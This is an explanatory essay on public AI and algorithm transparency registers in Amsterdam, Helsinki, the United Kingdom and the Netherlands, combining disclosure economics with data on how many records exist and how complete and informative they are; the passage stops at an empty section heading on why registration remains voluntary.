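# AI transparency registers: whether they are used, and what makes disclosure informative

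## What transparency registers are and why organisations may stay silent

A transparency register is a public list, sometimes called an inventory, in which organisations describe AI or algorithmic systems in a fixed format. Most registers belong to governments. A city or ministry lists the software it uses to route complaints, enforce parking rules or assess benefit claims. Each record describes one system or one use of a system, and the register's schema is the set of fields that a record should fill. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active repositories of this kind worldwide. Governments are still starting new ones. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat released a trial version of a federal register in November 2025, and Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*,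 expects the trend to grow.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish model reports (also called system cards or model cards), each of which describes one model's abilities, risks and tests. Many also publish a safety framework, which explains how the company will assess and manage severe risks from its models. These documents follow no common schema, but they have the same problem as a government register, which is that publication alone achieves little. Disclosure is informative only if it changes what a competent reader believes about a system or does about it.

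### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first two public AI registers in September 2020 with Saidot, a Finnish company that makes AI transparency software. Amsterdam Smart City, a platform for urban projects, announced the launch alongside a white paper by Meeri Haataja, Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio. According to its summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the white paper describes a register as a standardised, searchable and archivable account of the decisions and assumptions behind an algorithm, from its development until its retirement. It recommends that every record cover eight subjects: purpose and impacts, accountability, datasets, data processing, non-discrimination, human oversight, risks and their mitigation, and explainability. Haataja and colleagues intended registers for several kinds of reader, including individual citizens and independent auditors,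 and hoped that registers would involve people in decisions about public algorithms and build mutual trust.

The cities used different criteria for what to register. *Transparency for Smart Cities* reported at the time that Amsterdam counted software that predicts, decides or advises using data analysis, statistics or self-learning, while Helsinki also included simpler programs that residents might think of as AI. Helsinki's register started with five entries, which Strategic Finance's *Opening a Window on Government AI* lists as the public library system and four municipal chatbots. Amsterdam's started with three: a system that checks parked cars, a tool that uses keywords to send complaints about public space to the right department, and a model that estimates the probability that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists.

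Within a month the philosopher Luciano Floridi had praised the project in an editorial. Cath and Jansen (2021) replied in *Dutch Comfort*, still the best-known criticism of registers. As they present his case, Floridi valued the registers because they showed AI as an ordinary public utility, and because the possibility that someone might look would be enough to change what officials do. Cath and Jansen doubted both points. They argued that the eight entries covered "largely uncontentious" uses and left out welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most damage. The omission stood out in the Netherlands, where a court had recently ruled against an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2021 the Dutch government fell after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of child benefit fraud.

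Cath and Jansen also objected that a municipal register shows only the municipality's own systems. Amsterdam's parking record left out the commercial scanning vehicles on the same streets, and a record about crowd monitoring omitted the police's trial of facial recognition in the same places. During 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's homepage, including one for a system that used gait recognition to monitor social distancing, and Cath and Jansen could find no explanation. They called the result "ethics theater", by analogy with security checks that reassure travellers without protecting them. They also thought that a list of systems already in use diverts attention from whether a city should have adopted them at all.

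It was early to judge some of this. The registers were pilots, and Strategic Finance reported that Amsterdam's head of public technology, Aik van Eemeren, had promised the city's would eventually include all its algorithms. "Uncontentious" is also a poor description of the holiday-rental model, which singles out people for suspicion of an offence. But DataEthics.eu's *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* counted more than thirty AI projects under way in the two cities, so the registers' eight records covered about a quarter of them at most, though some of those projects may not yet have been in service. The point about other authorities' systems would hold even if the city's list of its own systems were flawless. The worry about policing has since proved partly justified. The European Union's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems but, as Peljto and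 colleagues note, puts those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public.

### From a system to a consequence

Floridi and his critics were partly talking about different things. A register can be "used" in the sense that organisations file records in it, or in the sense that people read the records and act on them. It can have one kind of use without the other. A ministry may file hundreds of careful records that nobody opens, and a journalist may search closely through a register that omits every newsworthy system.

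Filing takes more work than is visible on the finished page. In their study of how organisations implement registers, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) describe how staff gather documentation, review it, translate it for the intended audience, publish it, and then keep the record up to date until the algorithm is retired. An organisation can stall at any of these steps without deciding to hide anything.

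Suppose a city scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud, and the scores are wrong more often for one group of claimants than for others. The register can help only if the tool falls within its scope. Peljto and colleagues point out that European Commission guidelines from February 2025 give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that do not count as AI. Yet a simple statistical score can still decide whose benefits an office investigates. If the tool is in scope, the city still has to file a record for it. Coverage is the share of systems with a record among those that should be registered.

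If the schema has no field for error rates by group, the city can fill in every field and the reader will still learn nothing about the fault. This is a structural omission. If the field exists and the city leaves it blank, the gap is a reporting omission, and it lowers completion, the share of requested fields that hold an answer. A stricter duty to answer can fix a reporting omission but not a structural one. Missing records and blank fields also compound. If half of a city's systems have records, and half of those records give an error rate, readers can find the error rate of one system in four.

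Someone also has to check what the record says. The body that fills it in usually runs the system too, and Peljto and colleagues observe that registers typically require no independent verification. The record also needs readers. Few benefit claimants will study a register, so most of the reading falls to intermediaries such as journalists, auditors, researchers, campaign groups and regulators. Cath and Jansen describe these intermediaries as a small group, short of money and overworked. Finally, the reader needs some power to act, such as a right to sue, a regulator's authority or a newspaper's audience. In the Dutch welfare case, a coalition of campaigners and lawyers was able to sue and won, although the government had disclosed little about how the system worked and no register listed it.

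If officials behave better because someone might look, as Floridi argues, a register can do good even if nobody visits it. The research that Peljto and colleagues review partly supports this. It tends to find that registers do more for internal governance than for outside scrutiny, because filing a record makes staff think about a system's purpose and risks. But this can only help with systems that the organisation files a record for, and where filing is voluntary, the organisation decides which ones to include.

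### Unravelling

Economists have a reason to expect voluntary disclosure to work, which they call unravelling. People take silence as bad news, so everyone except the worst discloses voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyer can count them afterwards at no cost. The seller may be vague but may not lie. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model of a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman can do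 no better than disclose everything relevant.

Grossman found that, under his assumptions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, even when the seller is a monopolist.

Suppose the quality of firms runs evenly from 0 to 100. Readers judge a firm that discloses by its true quality, and a silent firm by the average quality of all silent firms. If every firm is silent, that average is 50, so every firm above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent firms then average 25, so those above 25 gain by disclosing too. Once they do, the average falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the firm at 0 has no reason to disclose.

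Now let disclosure cost an amount c, in the same units as quality. A firm of quality q ends up with q − c if it discloses. If all firms below some threshold t stay silent, silence is worth t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 10, firms of quality below 20 stay silent. If it costs 30, those below 60 stay silent, and at 50 nobody discloses. At a cost of 30, a firm of quality 55 would keep 25 after disclosing but is worth 30 if it says nothing, so it stays silent even though it is better than average. Silence therefore reveals less about any particular firm as the cost of disclosure rises.

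Costs on that scale are plausible in some fields. Levin, Peck and Ye argue that drug manufacturers spend heavily to certify that a drug is safe and effective, and that much of the money goes on showing its quality rather than discovering it. For an AI developer or a public agency, disclosure might take staff time and legal review, and might risk helping attackers or competitors. Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify, and found that a warranty can replace disclosure if buyer and seller can both observe a failure. For example, a carmaker can promise to pay for breakdowns instead of explaining its engineering.

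### What the argument needs

Low cost is one of several conditions, and claims must also be truthful, or at least checkable. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can test. Registers contain both kinds of statement. An outsider with access could verify which datasets a city used, but a statement that the city "takes fairness seriously" is closer to the doctor's claim, and an agency with a poor system can write it as easily as one with a good system.

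Readers must also know that the organisation has the information. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, build on the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 result that when some sellers do not know their own quality, sellers with bad news can hide among them, and disclosure stays partial. The effect is large in the example above. If disclosure is free but one firm in nine has never measured its quality, and so has nothing to disclose, informed firms below 25 also stay silent, because the silent group as a whole averages 25. Agencies can hide in the same way on an AI register. A blank field for error rates may mean that the rates are bad or that nobody measured them, and an agency that suspects the worst has a reason not to measure. Asseyer and Weksler also find that a regulator who wants to inform the market as much as possible should prefer a less precise test than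 a profit-seeking certifier would choose, because more sellers will then seek certification and disclose the result.

Milgrom's main result assumes that the customer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. When the customer can take in only some of the available facts, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Developers have plenty of room to select facts this way in a long model report whose format they chose. They have less room under a fixed schema, because everyone answers the same questions and readers can see any gaps.

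An organisation must also have something to lose by staying silent. Grossman's seller loses money when buyers assume the worst. A frontier developer's customers and investors might react similarly, but a welfare office's claimants cannot go elsewhere. Any penalty for the office has to come from elected politicians, courts or the press, most of whom will never notice that a record is missing.

That leaves the readers' own suspicion, which theorists had mostly assumed. The first theoretical question that Dranove and Jin (2010) set out to address in their review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, is why unravelling fails to make sellers disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied the question with a laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not shown.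 They also asked players about their beliefs, which let them distinguish a sender's misjudgement from a sensible response to lenient receivers.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders therefore withheld bad news mostly because they correctly expected receivers to judge silence too leniently.

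A minority of trusting readers is enough to produce this. In the earlier example, with firms spread evenly from 0 to 100, suppose a quarter of readers value any silent firm at 50, the average of all firms, while the rest reason correctly about who stays silent. Firms below 20 then keep quiet even when disclosure is free. If disclosure costs 10, the threshold rises to 36, compared with 20 when every reader reasons correctly. Feedback could in principle correct the trusting quarter, but readers of a register get very little of it, since they seldom find out how an unregistered system performed.

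## The United Kingdom's algorithmic transparency records

The United Kingdom published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, explains the need for the standard partly by pointing to a 2020 scandal, in which an algorithm that graded pupils who could not sit exams during the pandemic favoured those at private schools. The standard is a template that organisations complete for publication in a public repository on the government's website, GOV.UK. Filing was voluntary at first, and few organisations did it. The government then made it compulsory for central departments by policy, without passing a law, so the British case shows how far a government can fill a register without legislation.

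### What departments have to record

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a department to file a record for any algorithmic tool that either has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or deals directly with the public. A tool can have significant influence even if it only sorts or scores cases before an official decides. The standard covers statistical models as well as AI, including the simple regression scores that the European Commission's guidelines leave out. The duty starts when a tool reaches its pilot stage, and the department should update the record when it retires the tool.

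The same software can be in or out of scope depending on how it is used. A program that turns handwriting into text is out of scope if an archive uses it, but in scope if a department uses it to read application forms, because people whose handwriting it misreads could lose access to a service. Models that forecast demand or flood risk are out of scope because they do not bear on decisions about particular people. Microsoft's Copilot assistant is also out of scope when civil servants use it to summarise meetings, but a tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation is in scope. If an official pastes a complaint into a general-purpose assistant and acts on the summary, that assistant is arguably in scope too, but the department cannot file a record unless it knows about the use.

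The requirement applies to ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to other central bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public, but not to councils or the police. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the scheme, confirmed in its *Response* to a freedom of information request that police forces had submitted just two records, one jointly from the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces and the other from West Midlands Police. Cath and Jansen complained of the same gap in Amsterdam.

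The policy's exemptions are modelled on freedom of information law. Officials publish whatever they would release if they had written a full record and someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. If some details are sensitive, they can describe them more broadly, or mark the field "exempt" and give a reason. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, though the government expects this to be rare. In the policy, the government also warns departments against claiming commercial confidentiality too freely, and tells them to make their expectations clear to suppliers when they invite bids.

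### When it became compulsory

Sources date the requirement to either 2024 or 2025 because the government introduced it in stages. It announced the requirement on 6 February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. The rollout began that March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In May, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament that the first phase covered the 16 largest ministerial departments and the tax authority. He expected their first records by the end of July, and said that any department with no tools in scope would have to submit a nil return.

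Bhatti had promised a final policy on scope and exemptions by the end of May 2024, but the government did not publish it until 17 December, when it also released a batch of new records. In November, another minister had said in an answer, also on Parallel Parliament, that departments were still working on their drafts. In February 2025 the government added the standard to the rules that departments follow when they seek approval for digital spending, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). According to the OECD article, the standard became mandatory in 2025, but a minister told Parliament in November 2025 that departments had been obliged to comply "since February 2024". The order dates from February 2024, but for most of that year departments had no published rules defining what they had to file.

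In the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led the work at the Government Digital Service (now part of DSIT), explained the delay. Ministers had agreed to the policy, she said, but "just because something is agreed in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records.

### How many records there are

The Government Digital Service counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of which it had added in the previous twelve months. The repository therefore held only about six in the spring of 2024, two and a half years after its launch. Growth since then has been fairly steady. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which collected every record on GOV.UK, contained 136 from 73 public bodies by August 2026. GOV.UK's page index, *Document type*, listed 155 on 23 November 2026.

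| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 6 | derived from Government Digital Service |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| August 2026 | 136 | Tesseract Academy |
| November 2026 | 155 | *Document type* |

Public bodies have added about five records a month since May 2025, compared with about six in total during the voluntary years. The requirement explains this change better than any other event in the period, although central staff also helped departments find their tools and write the records. AI use was also growing, but the number of tools in government is very unlikely to have risen 25-fold in two and a half years.

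In November 2025 ministers told Parliament that departments had published "over 36" records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), but the Government Digital Service had already published more than 70 by the middle of that year. The lower figure may come from the Service's announcement in May, which mentioned 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies.

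### Why nobody can calculate coverage

Outsiders do not know how many tools are in scope or how many of those have a record. The total of 155 includes records from councils and police forces, which file voluntarily. It also appears to include some tools that the policy does not require anyone to register. For example, the Met Office has a record for the supercomputer that produces its weather forecasts, although such forecasting models normally fall outside the scope.

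The number of tools in scope is even harder to find. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked how many AI tools central government was using. The minister Ian Murray replied in February that "there is no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Eleven days earlier, when asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, he had pointed to the transparency repository (Parallel Parliament).

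Even a complete tally would include many tools that need no record, such as internal chatbots. Officials have something closer to a count of the tools that do need one, because the Government Digital Service asked every organisation in the rollout to map its tools in scope. It reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as of March 2025. If it published the mapping results for each department, including nil returns, readers could at least tell a department that found no tools from one that found twelve and registered three. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* offers the template, guidance, policy and records, but not these results.

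The claim about the end of 2025 also leaves out agencies and other arm's-length bodies, which provide many front-line services, and any tool that a department adopted or discovered after March 2025. It relies on each department's own search, so a department that looked carelessly and found only two tools could register both and count as complete.

Outside lists can partly check the official register's coverage. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register, Tracking Automated Government, and its *ATRS joint letter* (2024) directed readers there. Someone could count how many of the listed tools that meet the official scope test have an official record. If 20 out of 50 did, coverage would be around 40%. The estimate would be rough, because outsiders tend to hear about tools that have already caused an argument, and departments may be more or less likely to register those than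 others. The check would still identify specific tools with missing records, and departments would have to explain each omission.

### What happens to a department that does not publish

The standard is a policy rather than a law, so nobody can fine a department for ignoring it. The government relies on its control of spending to get departments to comply. Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that a team asking for money for a tool covered by the standard "must commit to publishing" a record before it receives the funds.

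The UK government's guidance for applicants, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is more lenient. A team can meet the commitment by showing how it plans to publish. Only requests rated high for risk and importance, or marked for central control, have to explain how they will comply. A team that answers "no" must give its reasons, but the answer "will not lead to an automatic rejection". A department can therefore refuse to publish and still get its money, unless officials have tightened the practice since February 2025.

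The check also happens when the department asks for funds, which is usually before there is anything to record, so someone has to go back later to see whether the department published the promised record. A tool that is already running may not need new approval, and the same is true of an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already rents.

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending on Parliament's behalf, surveyed government bodies for a report published in March 2024. Only 8 of 32 said that they always or usually complied with the standard. The 32 were probably the bodies that had already deployed AI, since the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) puts these at 37% of the 87 that responded. The audit office's report came out five weeks after ministers announced the requirement, so the answers mostly describe the period when compliance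 was voluntary. The whole repository held about six records at the time, so some of the eight either had no tools in scope or overestimated their compliance.

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who follow up the auditors' work, took evidence in January 2025. DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, conceded to the committee that "there's more to do on transparency", Computer Weekly reported. In its March report, the committee objected that the repository had held just 33 records in January and that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. It doubted whether DSIT had enough leverage over other departments, and asked DSIT to report within six months on how far each was complying.

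DSIT's letters to the committee in 2026 do not appear to contain that information. The May letter covers old computer systems, skills, procurement and leadership, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). In July Mian (2026), Munby's successor, answered a follow-up from the committee about digital skills and did not mention transparency records. DSIT may have considered the matter closed after an earlier letter about the recommendations, which the Public Accounts Committee published in December 2025. The number of records had risen by then, but the committee cannot tell from that increase which departments are behind.

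### What a reader learns from a record

The template has two tiers. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for staff who fill it in, the first tier is for the general public, and each answer should be no more than a couple of sentences. The second is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies, and covers ownership, suppliers, the decision process, technical design and risks. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, but collecting it can take much longer because it may involve data scientists, lawyers, press officers and an outside company.

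The guidance includes a model answer about an imaginary council that uses an algorithm to assign children to secondary schools. The first tier explains the tool's purpose and its criteria, which include students' preferences, distance and special educational needs. It also says that staff used to apply the criteria by hand, that appeals occasionally revealed mistakes, and that the council introduced the tool partly to reduce errors. A parent would get a fair idea of what the tool does and an email address for questions, but would not learn how often the old process made mistakes, how often the tool does, or whether the tool's mistakes disproportionately affect children with special needs. The answer mentions that the council receives many appeals but doesn't explain how to challenge a decision.

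Such facts belong in the second tier, which has fields for who is accountable for the tool, what part any supplier played, the model's performance, and appeals. Because the schema has room for an error rate, a record without one is usually a reporting omission. But a team can also fill the field without giving a figure. The policy allows "flexibility" over how much technical information to provide, and recommends general descriptions where detail would be sensitive. A sentence such as "the team tested the model and found its accuracy acceptable" would count towards completion, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it.

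The repository includes a Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency tool that scores garages carrying out the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test for cars, to decide which of them inspectors should visit. The Government Digital Service's announcement says the tool "helps identify potential non-compliance". Suppose inspectors find serious faults at 30% of the garages with high scores. The tool is nearly worthless if they also find them at 28% of garages picked at random, and very good if the random figure is 5%. The announcement's description fits both cases. A useful disclosure would include both percentages, because a garage owner who wanted to contest a visit, or a minister deciding whether to keep paying for the tool, would need them.

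The guidance warns that someone who knows how a fraud model works might change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. This is a good reason for departments to withhold thresholds and some data sources, and it applies most strongly to the tools that do the most harm when they are wrong. But an overall error rate would be of little help to a fraudster, so the risk of cheating is a poor reason to withhold it.

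### Who reads the records

While officials were designing the standard, the research company BritainThinks ran a public engagement exercise for the government. It found that people wanted a short, plain account for everyone and fuller information for those with the expertise to examine it. The standard's two tiers follow from that finding. The exercise showed what information people wanted to be available, but people often approve of publishing documents they will never read.

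In May 2025 the Government Digital Service promised to assess whether existing records had achieved their original aims. Its roadmap lists an evaluation from March 2026 of how well the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. The entry describes the work as an analysis of the published records and gives no findings. Such an analysis can establish whether the records are clear and complete, but researchers would have to show them to people to find out whether they affect understanding or trust.

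Trust is also an odd measure of success. A record that disclosed a high error rate would be more informative than a bland one, but it should make a sensible reader trust the tool less. Officials who judge the scheme by how much it reassures people therefore have a reason to prefer bland records. The guidance already tends to favour them, since it treats public and media attention as a risk to "mitigate" and advises teams to have press officers ready and to get senior leaders' approval before submitting a record.

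The documented readers of the records are mostly intermediaries, and they have mostly counted them. The Public Accounts Committee cited the total of 33 as evidence that departments were doing too little, and officials then promised to publish more. That is a real effect, but the committee did not need the records' contents to achieve it.

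## The Dutch Algorithm Register

The Dutch government opened its national Algorithm Register in December 2022 with 109 records from 14 organisations, according to ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a government-commissioned study of the register's users. Although no law required anyone to file records, the register held 1,450 by June 2026, more than nine times as many as the British repository had that November.

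The register is part of the government's response to the childcare benefits scandal. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK, 2025) traces it partly to a motion by the MP Jesse Klaver, which is among the parliamentary papers on the scandal. One of Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet's interviewees recalled that the register was first meant to let citizens verify that the government was not discriminating unlawfully. The aim then widened to transparency about algorithms in general, which the interviewee called "very elusive" because nobody could work out from it what a record should contain.

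### Which algorithms belong in it

The ministry's guidance sorts algorithms into three categories. Category A is for AI systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. Category B is for other "impactful" algorithms. The Open State Foundation, a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, describes these in *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) as those that bring the government into direct contact with residents, for example by helping to decide on a benefit or issue a parking fine. Category C is for any other algorithm that an organisation chooses to list.

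Category B matters because it applies whether or not a program counts as AI. A fixed set of rules that picks out benefit claimants for investigation belongs there, even if the AI Act does not apply to it. Dutch officials call this automated risk selection, in which software chooses files for an official to examine. *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra* (2025), from the ministry's digital directorate (Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie), places such tools in category A or B, depending on the system. It also allows agencies to leave a tool out of the register, or to omit its risk indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection, but agencies must be able to justify doing so.

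Ministries register their algorithms because they have promised to and because parliament presses them. Ministerie van BZK (2023) told parliament that all the ministries had agreed in 2023 to have the register up to date in 2025, including at least their high-risk algorithms. In February 2025 parliament passed a motion by the MP Six Dijkstra (2025) asking every ministry for a plan to register its category B algorithms as well. One reply repeated the promise to register all high-risk systems by the end of 2025 and added that impactful algorithms would now get attention too (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The interior ministry reports to parliament each year on central government's progress, but it can only encourage municipalities and other bodies to take part.

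### How much of government it covers

| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 | ICTU |
| December 2024 | 610 | Open State |
| July 2025 | 1,034 | Algorithm Register |
| December 2025 | 1,306 | Algorithm Register |
| April 2026 | 1,421 | Algorithm Register |
| June 2026 | 1,450 | Algorithm Register |

The last four figures come from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Organisations added about 65 records a month between September and December 2025, as the ministries' deadline approached, and about 27 a month over the next five months. The ministry wants the register to hold 1,600 records by the end of 2026, according to *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on the government website Digital Government. Reaching that total from early June required about 21 new records a month, fewer than organisations had recently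 been adding, so the target was not demanding.

The dashboard also counted 513 affiliated organisations in June 2026, but affiliation only means that an organisation has joined. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda and Amstelveen had not joined. More than a third of the country's 342 municipalities had no records, down from the two-thirds that Open State found in December 2024. Amsterdam, which moved its own city register into the national one at the start of 2025, had 69 records. Asten, a small municipality near Eindhoven, had 13, and Eindhoven had six. Asten is unlikely to use twice as many algorithms as a city many times its size, so the counts probably depend heavily on how thoroughly each organisation has looked for algorithms it uses.

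The best-known estimate of coverage is Open State's, from December 2024. Of the 610 records published by then, 286 were for impactful algorithms and 25 for high-risk AI systems. Nearly all the rest were voluntary extras. For the total that should have been there, Open State turned to the developers of the Dutch fundamental rights assessment for algorithms (known by its Dutch initials, IAMA), who thought that a public organisation had ten impactful algorithms on average. They put the figure at about five for a small municipality, 20 for a larger one, and 20 to 30 for an agency that delivers services. The Netherlands has about 1,600 public organisations, so

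1,600 × 10 = 16,000, and 286 / 16,000 ≈ 1.8%.

Open State rounded this to 2%. The 16,000 is an estimate that includes systems still in development, and Open State was arguing for more transparency. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact average. If organisations averaged only two impactful algorithms each, coverage would still have been about 9%. Open State also cites a figure of 5% from the Netherlands Court of Audit.

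Figures from the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken, the social affairs ministry, allow a small check on the average. In 2025 the ministry reported that the Inlichtingenbureau, an agency that exchanges data about benefit claimants, had 16 category B algorithms and would publish five more that year. The total of 21 is within the range the IAMA developers gave for such agencies. If the share of impactful algorithms among the records has not changed since 2024, the register held about 680 of them in June 2026, or 4% of Open State's total. Coverage would then have roughly doubled in eighteen months but would still be very low.

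In 2024, the 15 ministries had together published 22 records, and five of them had published none, while municipalities had published 430. Some agencies have since reported that they have finished publishing their algorithms. The social affairs ministry wrote that the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays state pensions and child benefit, had published every category A and B algorithm it knew of. As with the British departments, that assurance depends on how well the agency searched. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says smaller organisations have too few staff to both adopt the technology and organise proper control of it.

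### How complete the records are

The most detailed measurement of the records' quality is in Martin Janssen's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (2023), which found that 54.86% of all fields were empty. Utrecht accounts for a good part of that average, because it left 83% of its fields blank and was one of the largest contributors, with 38 records when ICTU did its study. The field for describing a fundamental rights assessment was empty in 98% of records.

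Some of those blanks were legitimate, since an organisation that has done no assessment has nothing to describe, and one that built its own software has no supplier to name. The register therefore looks less complete than it was, but a reader could not tell whether a blank field was irrelevant or had been neglected.

Janssen also tested four kinds of field that should have a fixed format, such as dates and email addresses, and reported that on average only about 15% were correct. The test checked whether entries had the right format, not whether they were true, and it seems to have counted blanks as failures. The main fault was missing information. For example, only 8.55% of records had a valid web address, but 88.89% had no web address at all. If both figures refer to the same field, about three-quarters of the addresses that organisations did provide were valid.

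A correctly formatted record can still contain a false answer. Janssen found a record in which the organisation answered that its algorithm did not use the national population register, then explained in the next field how it did. Ministry staff checked every submission before publishing it but had missed the contradiction. Janssen also noticed that the schema had no field for robustness, meaning how well a system withstands faults and attacks.

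Users also noticed the gaps. In May and June 2023, ICTU interviewed 50 people, most of them professionals such as regulators and researchers, and watched them click through the site. Just over half thought it worked well, but empty and badly completed fields came first in ICTU's list of the most common complaints. Some interviewees suggested that organisations should have to choose an answer such as "not relevant", "not done" or "in progress" instead of leaving a field blank. Under that rule, an agency that had never assessed its algorithm would have to say so.

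These figures describe a register with fewer than 200 records, and nobody seems to have repeated Janssen's measurement on the current one. Open State's count from December 2024 measured some of the same things. Organisations reported a data protection assessment for 127 of the 610 algorithms and a fundamental rights assessment for 15, or 2.5%. Fundamental rights assessments were fairly new and not compulsory. The register stated only that someone had carried out an assessment and did not include the assessment itself.

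In September 2025 the government announced that it had asked its central audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, to test the quality and completeness of the records. By April 2026 officials described the task more modestly, as a study of how organisations experience publishing and how consistently they fill in the fields. The audit service does not appear to have published any findings yet. If it checks only consistency, it may find that every agency answers a question the same way without learning whether the answers are correct.

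### Readers and the disciplining effect

*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) is the fullest study of what the register does for the people who publish in it and for its intended readers. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a researcher at Utrecht University, interviewed 27 people from public organisations, oversight authorities and campaign groups, and analysed 33 policy documents. She found that organisations disclose selectively, and that neither the authorities nor the campaigners currently find registers useful.

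Nieuwenhuizen's interviews also support Peljto and colleagues' point that registers have an internal benefit, because staff learn about a system when they have to file a record on it. She calls this a potential "disciplining effect" and concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, similarly told Digital Government that the real work is the discussion that registration starts, including whether an organisation should stop using an algorithm.

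The evidence for this effect is thin. It comes from interviews, and some interviewees were predicting the effect rather than reporting it. In an early presentation of the research, the person quoted in support said "I think this disciplining effect would also apply to algorithms". Another warned that organisations want a register without providing the means to maintain it, so that it becomes "a kind of token gesture". Officials who run a register also have a reason to believe the work is worthwhile. Agencies could provide much stronger evidence by listing the algorithms they corrected or withdrew while preparing their records.

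A study of a single record gives some reason for doubt. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a welfare tool listed in the register of an unnamed Dutch city. Avola applies the legal rules on benefits to a claimant's data and advises the caseworker, who makes the decision. The researchers first worked with eight people: four municipal employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office, which investigates residents' complaints, and two from campaign groups, including Open State. Six of the eight then spent three hours drawing and correcting a map of everything around the tool, from its data sources to the routes for complaint.

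The outsiders found the record too abstract to use. It described the caseworker as the final decision-maker but left out how much time caseworkers had and how free they felt to disagree with the software. One of the ombudsman's staff thought that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The campaigners wanted to know what kind of algorithm this was and what happened after an incident report. On risk, the record listed a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment that the city had carried out, but gave no findings from either.

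The municipality then showed the researchers the rights assessment. In response to a question about which error measures the city had used, staff had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The assessment also mentioned legal tests done before the tool went into service, but didn't explain what they were. An ombudsman who obtained the document through a freedom of information request would still not know how often Avola is wrong.

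This city had completed the assessment, filed a record and opened its files to researchers, as registers are supposed to encourage, but it still had no error rate. One of its employees blamed a lack of expertise and resources. The register's question was whether an assessment existed, so having one was enough to answer it. De Troya and colleagues studied one tool with eight participants, and other records may be better. But the case suggests that any disciplining effect depends on what information the schema requires, and that staff will not necessarily take measurements just because they have to fill in a form about a system.

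### Why registration is still voluntary

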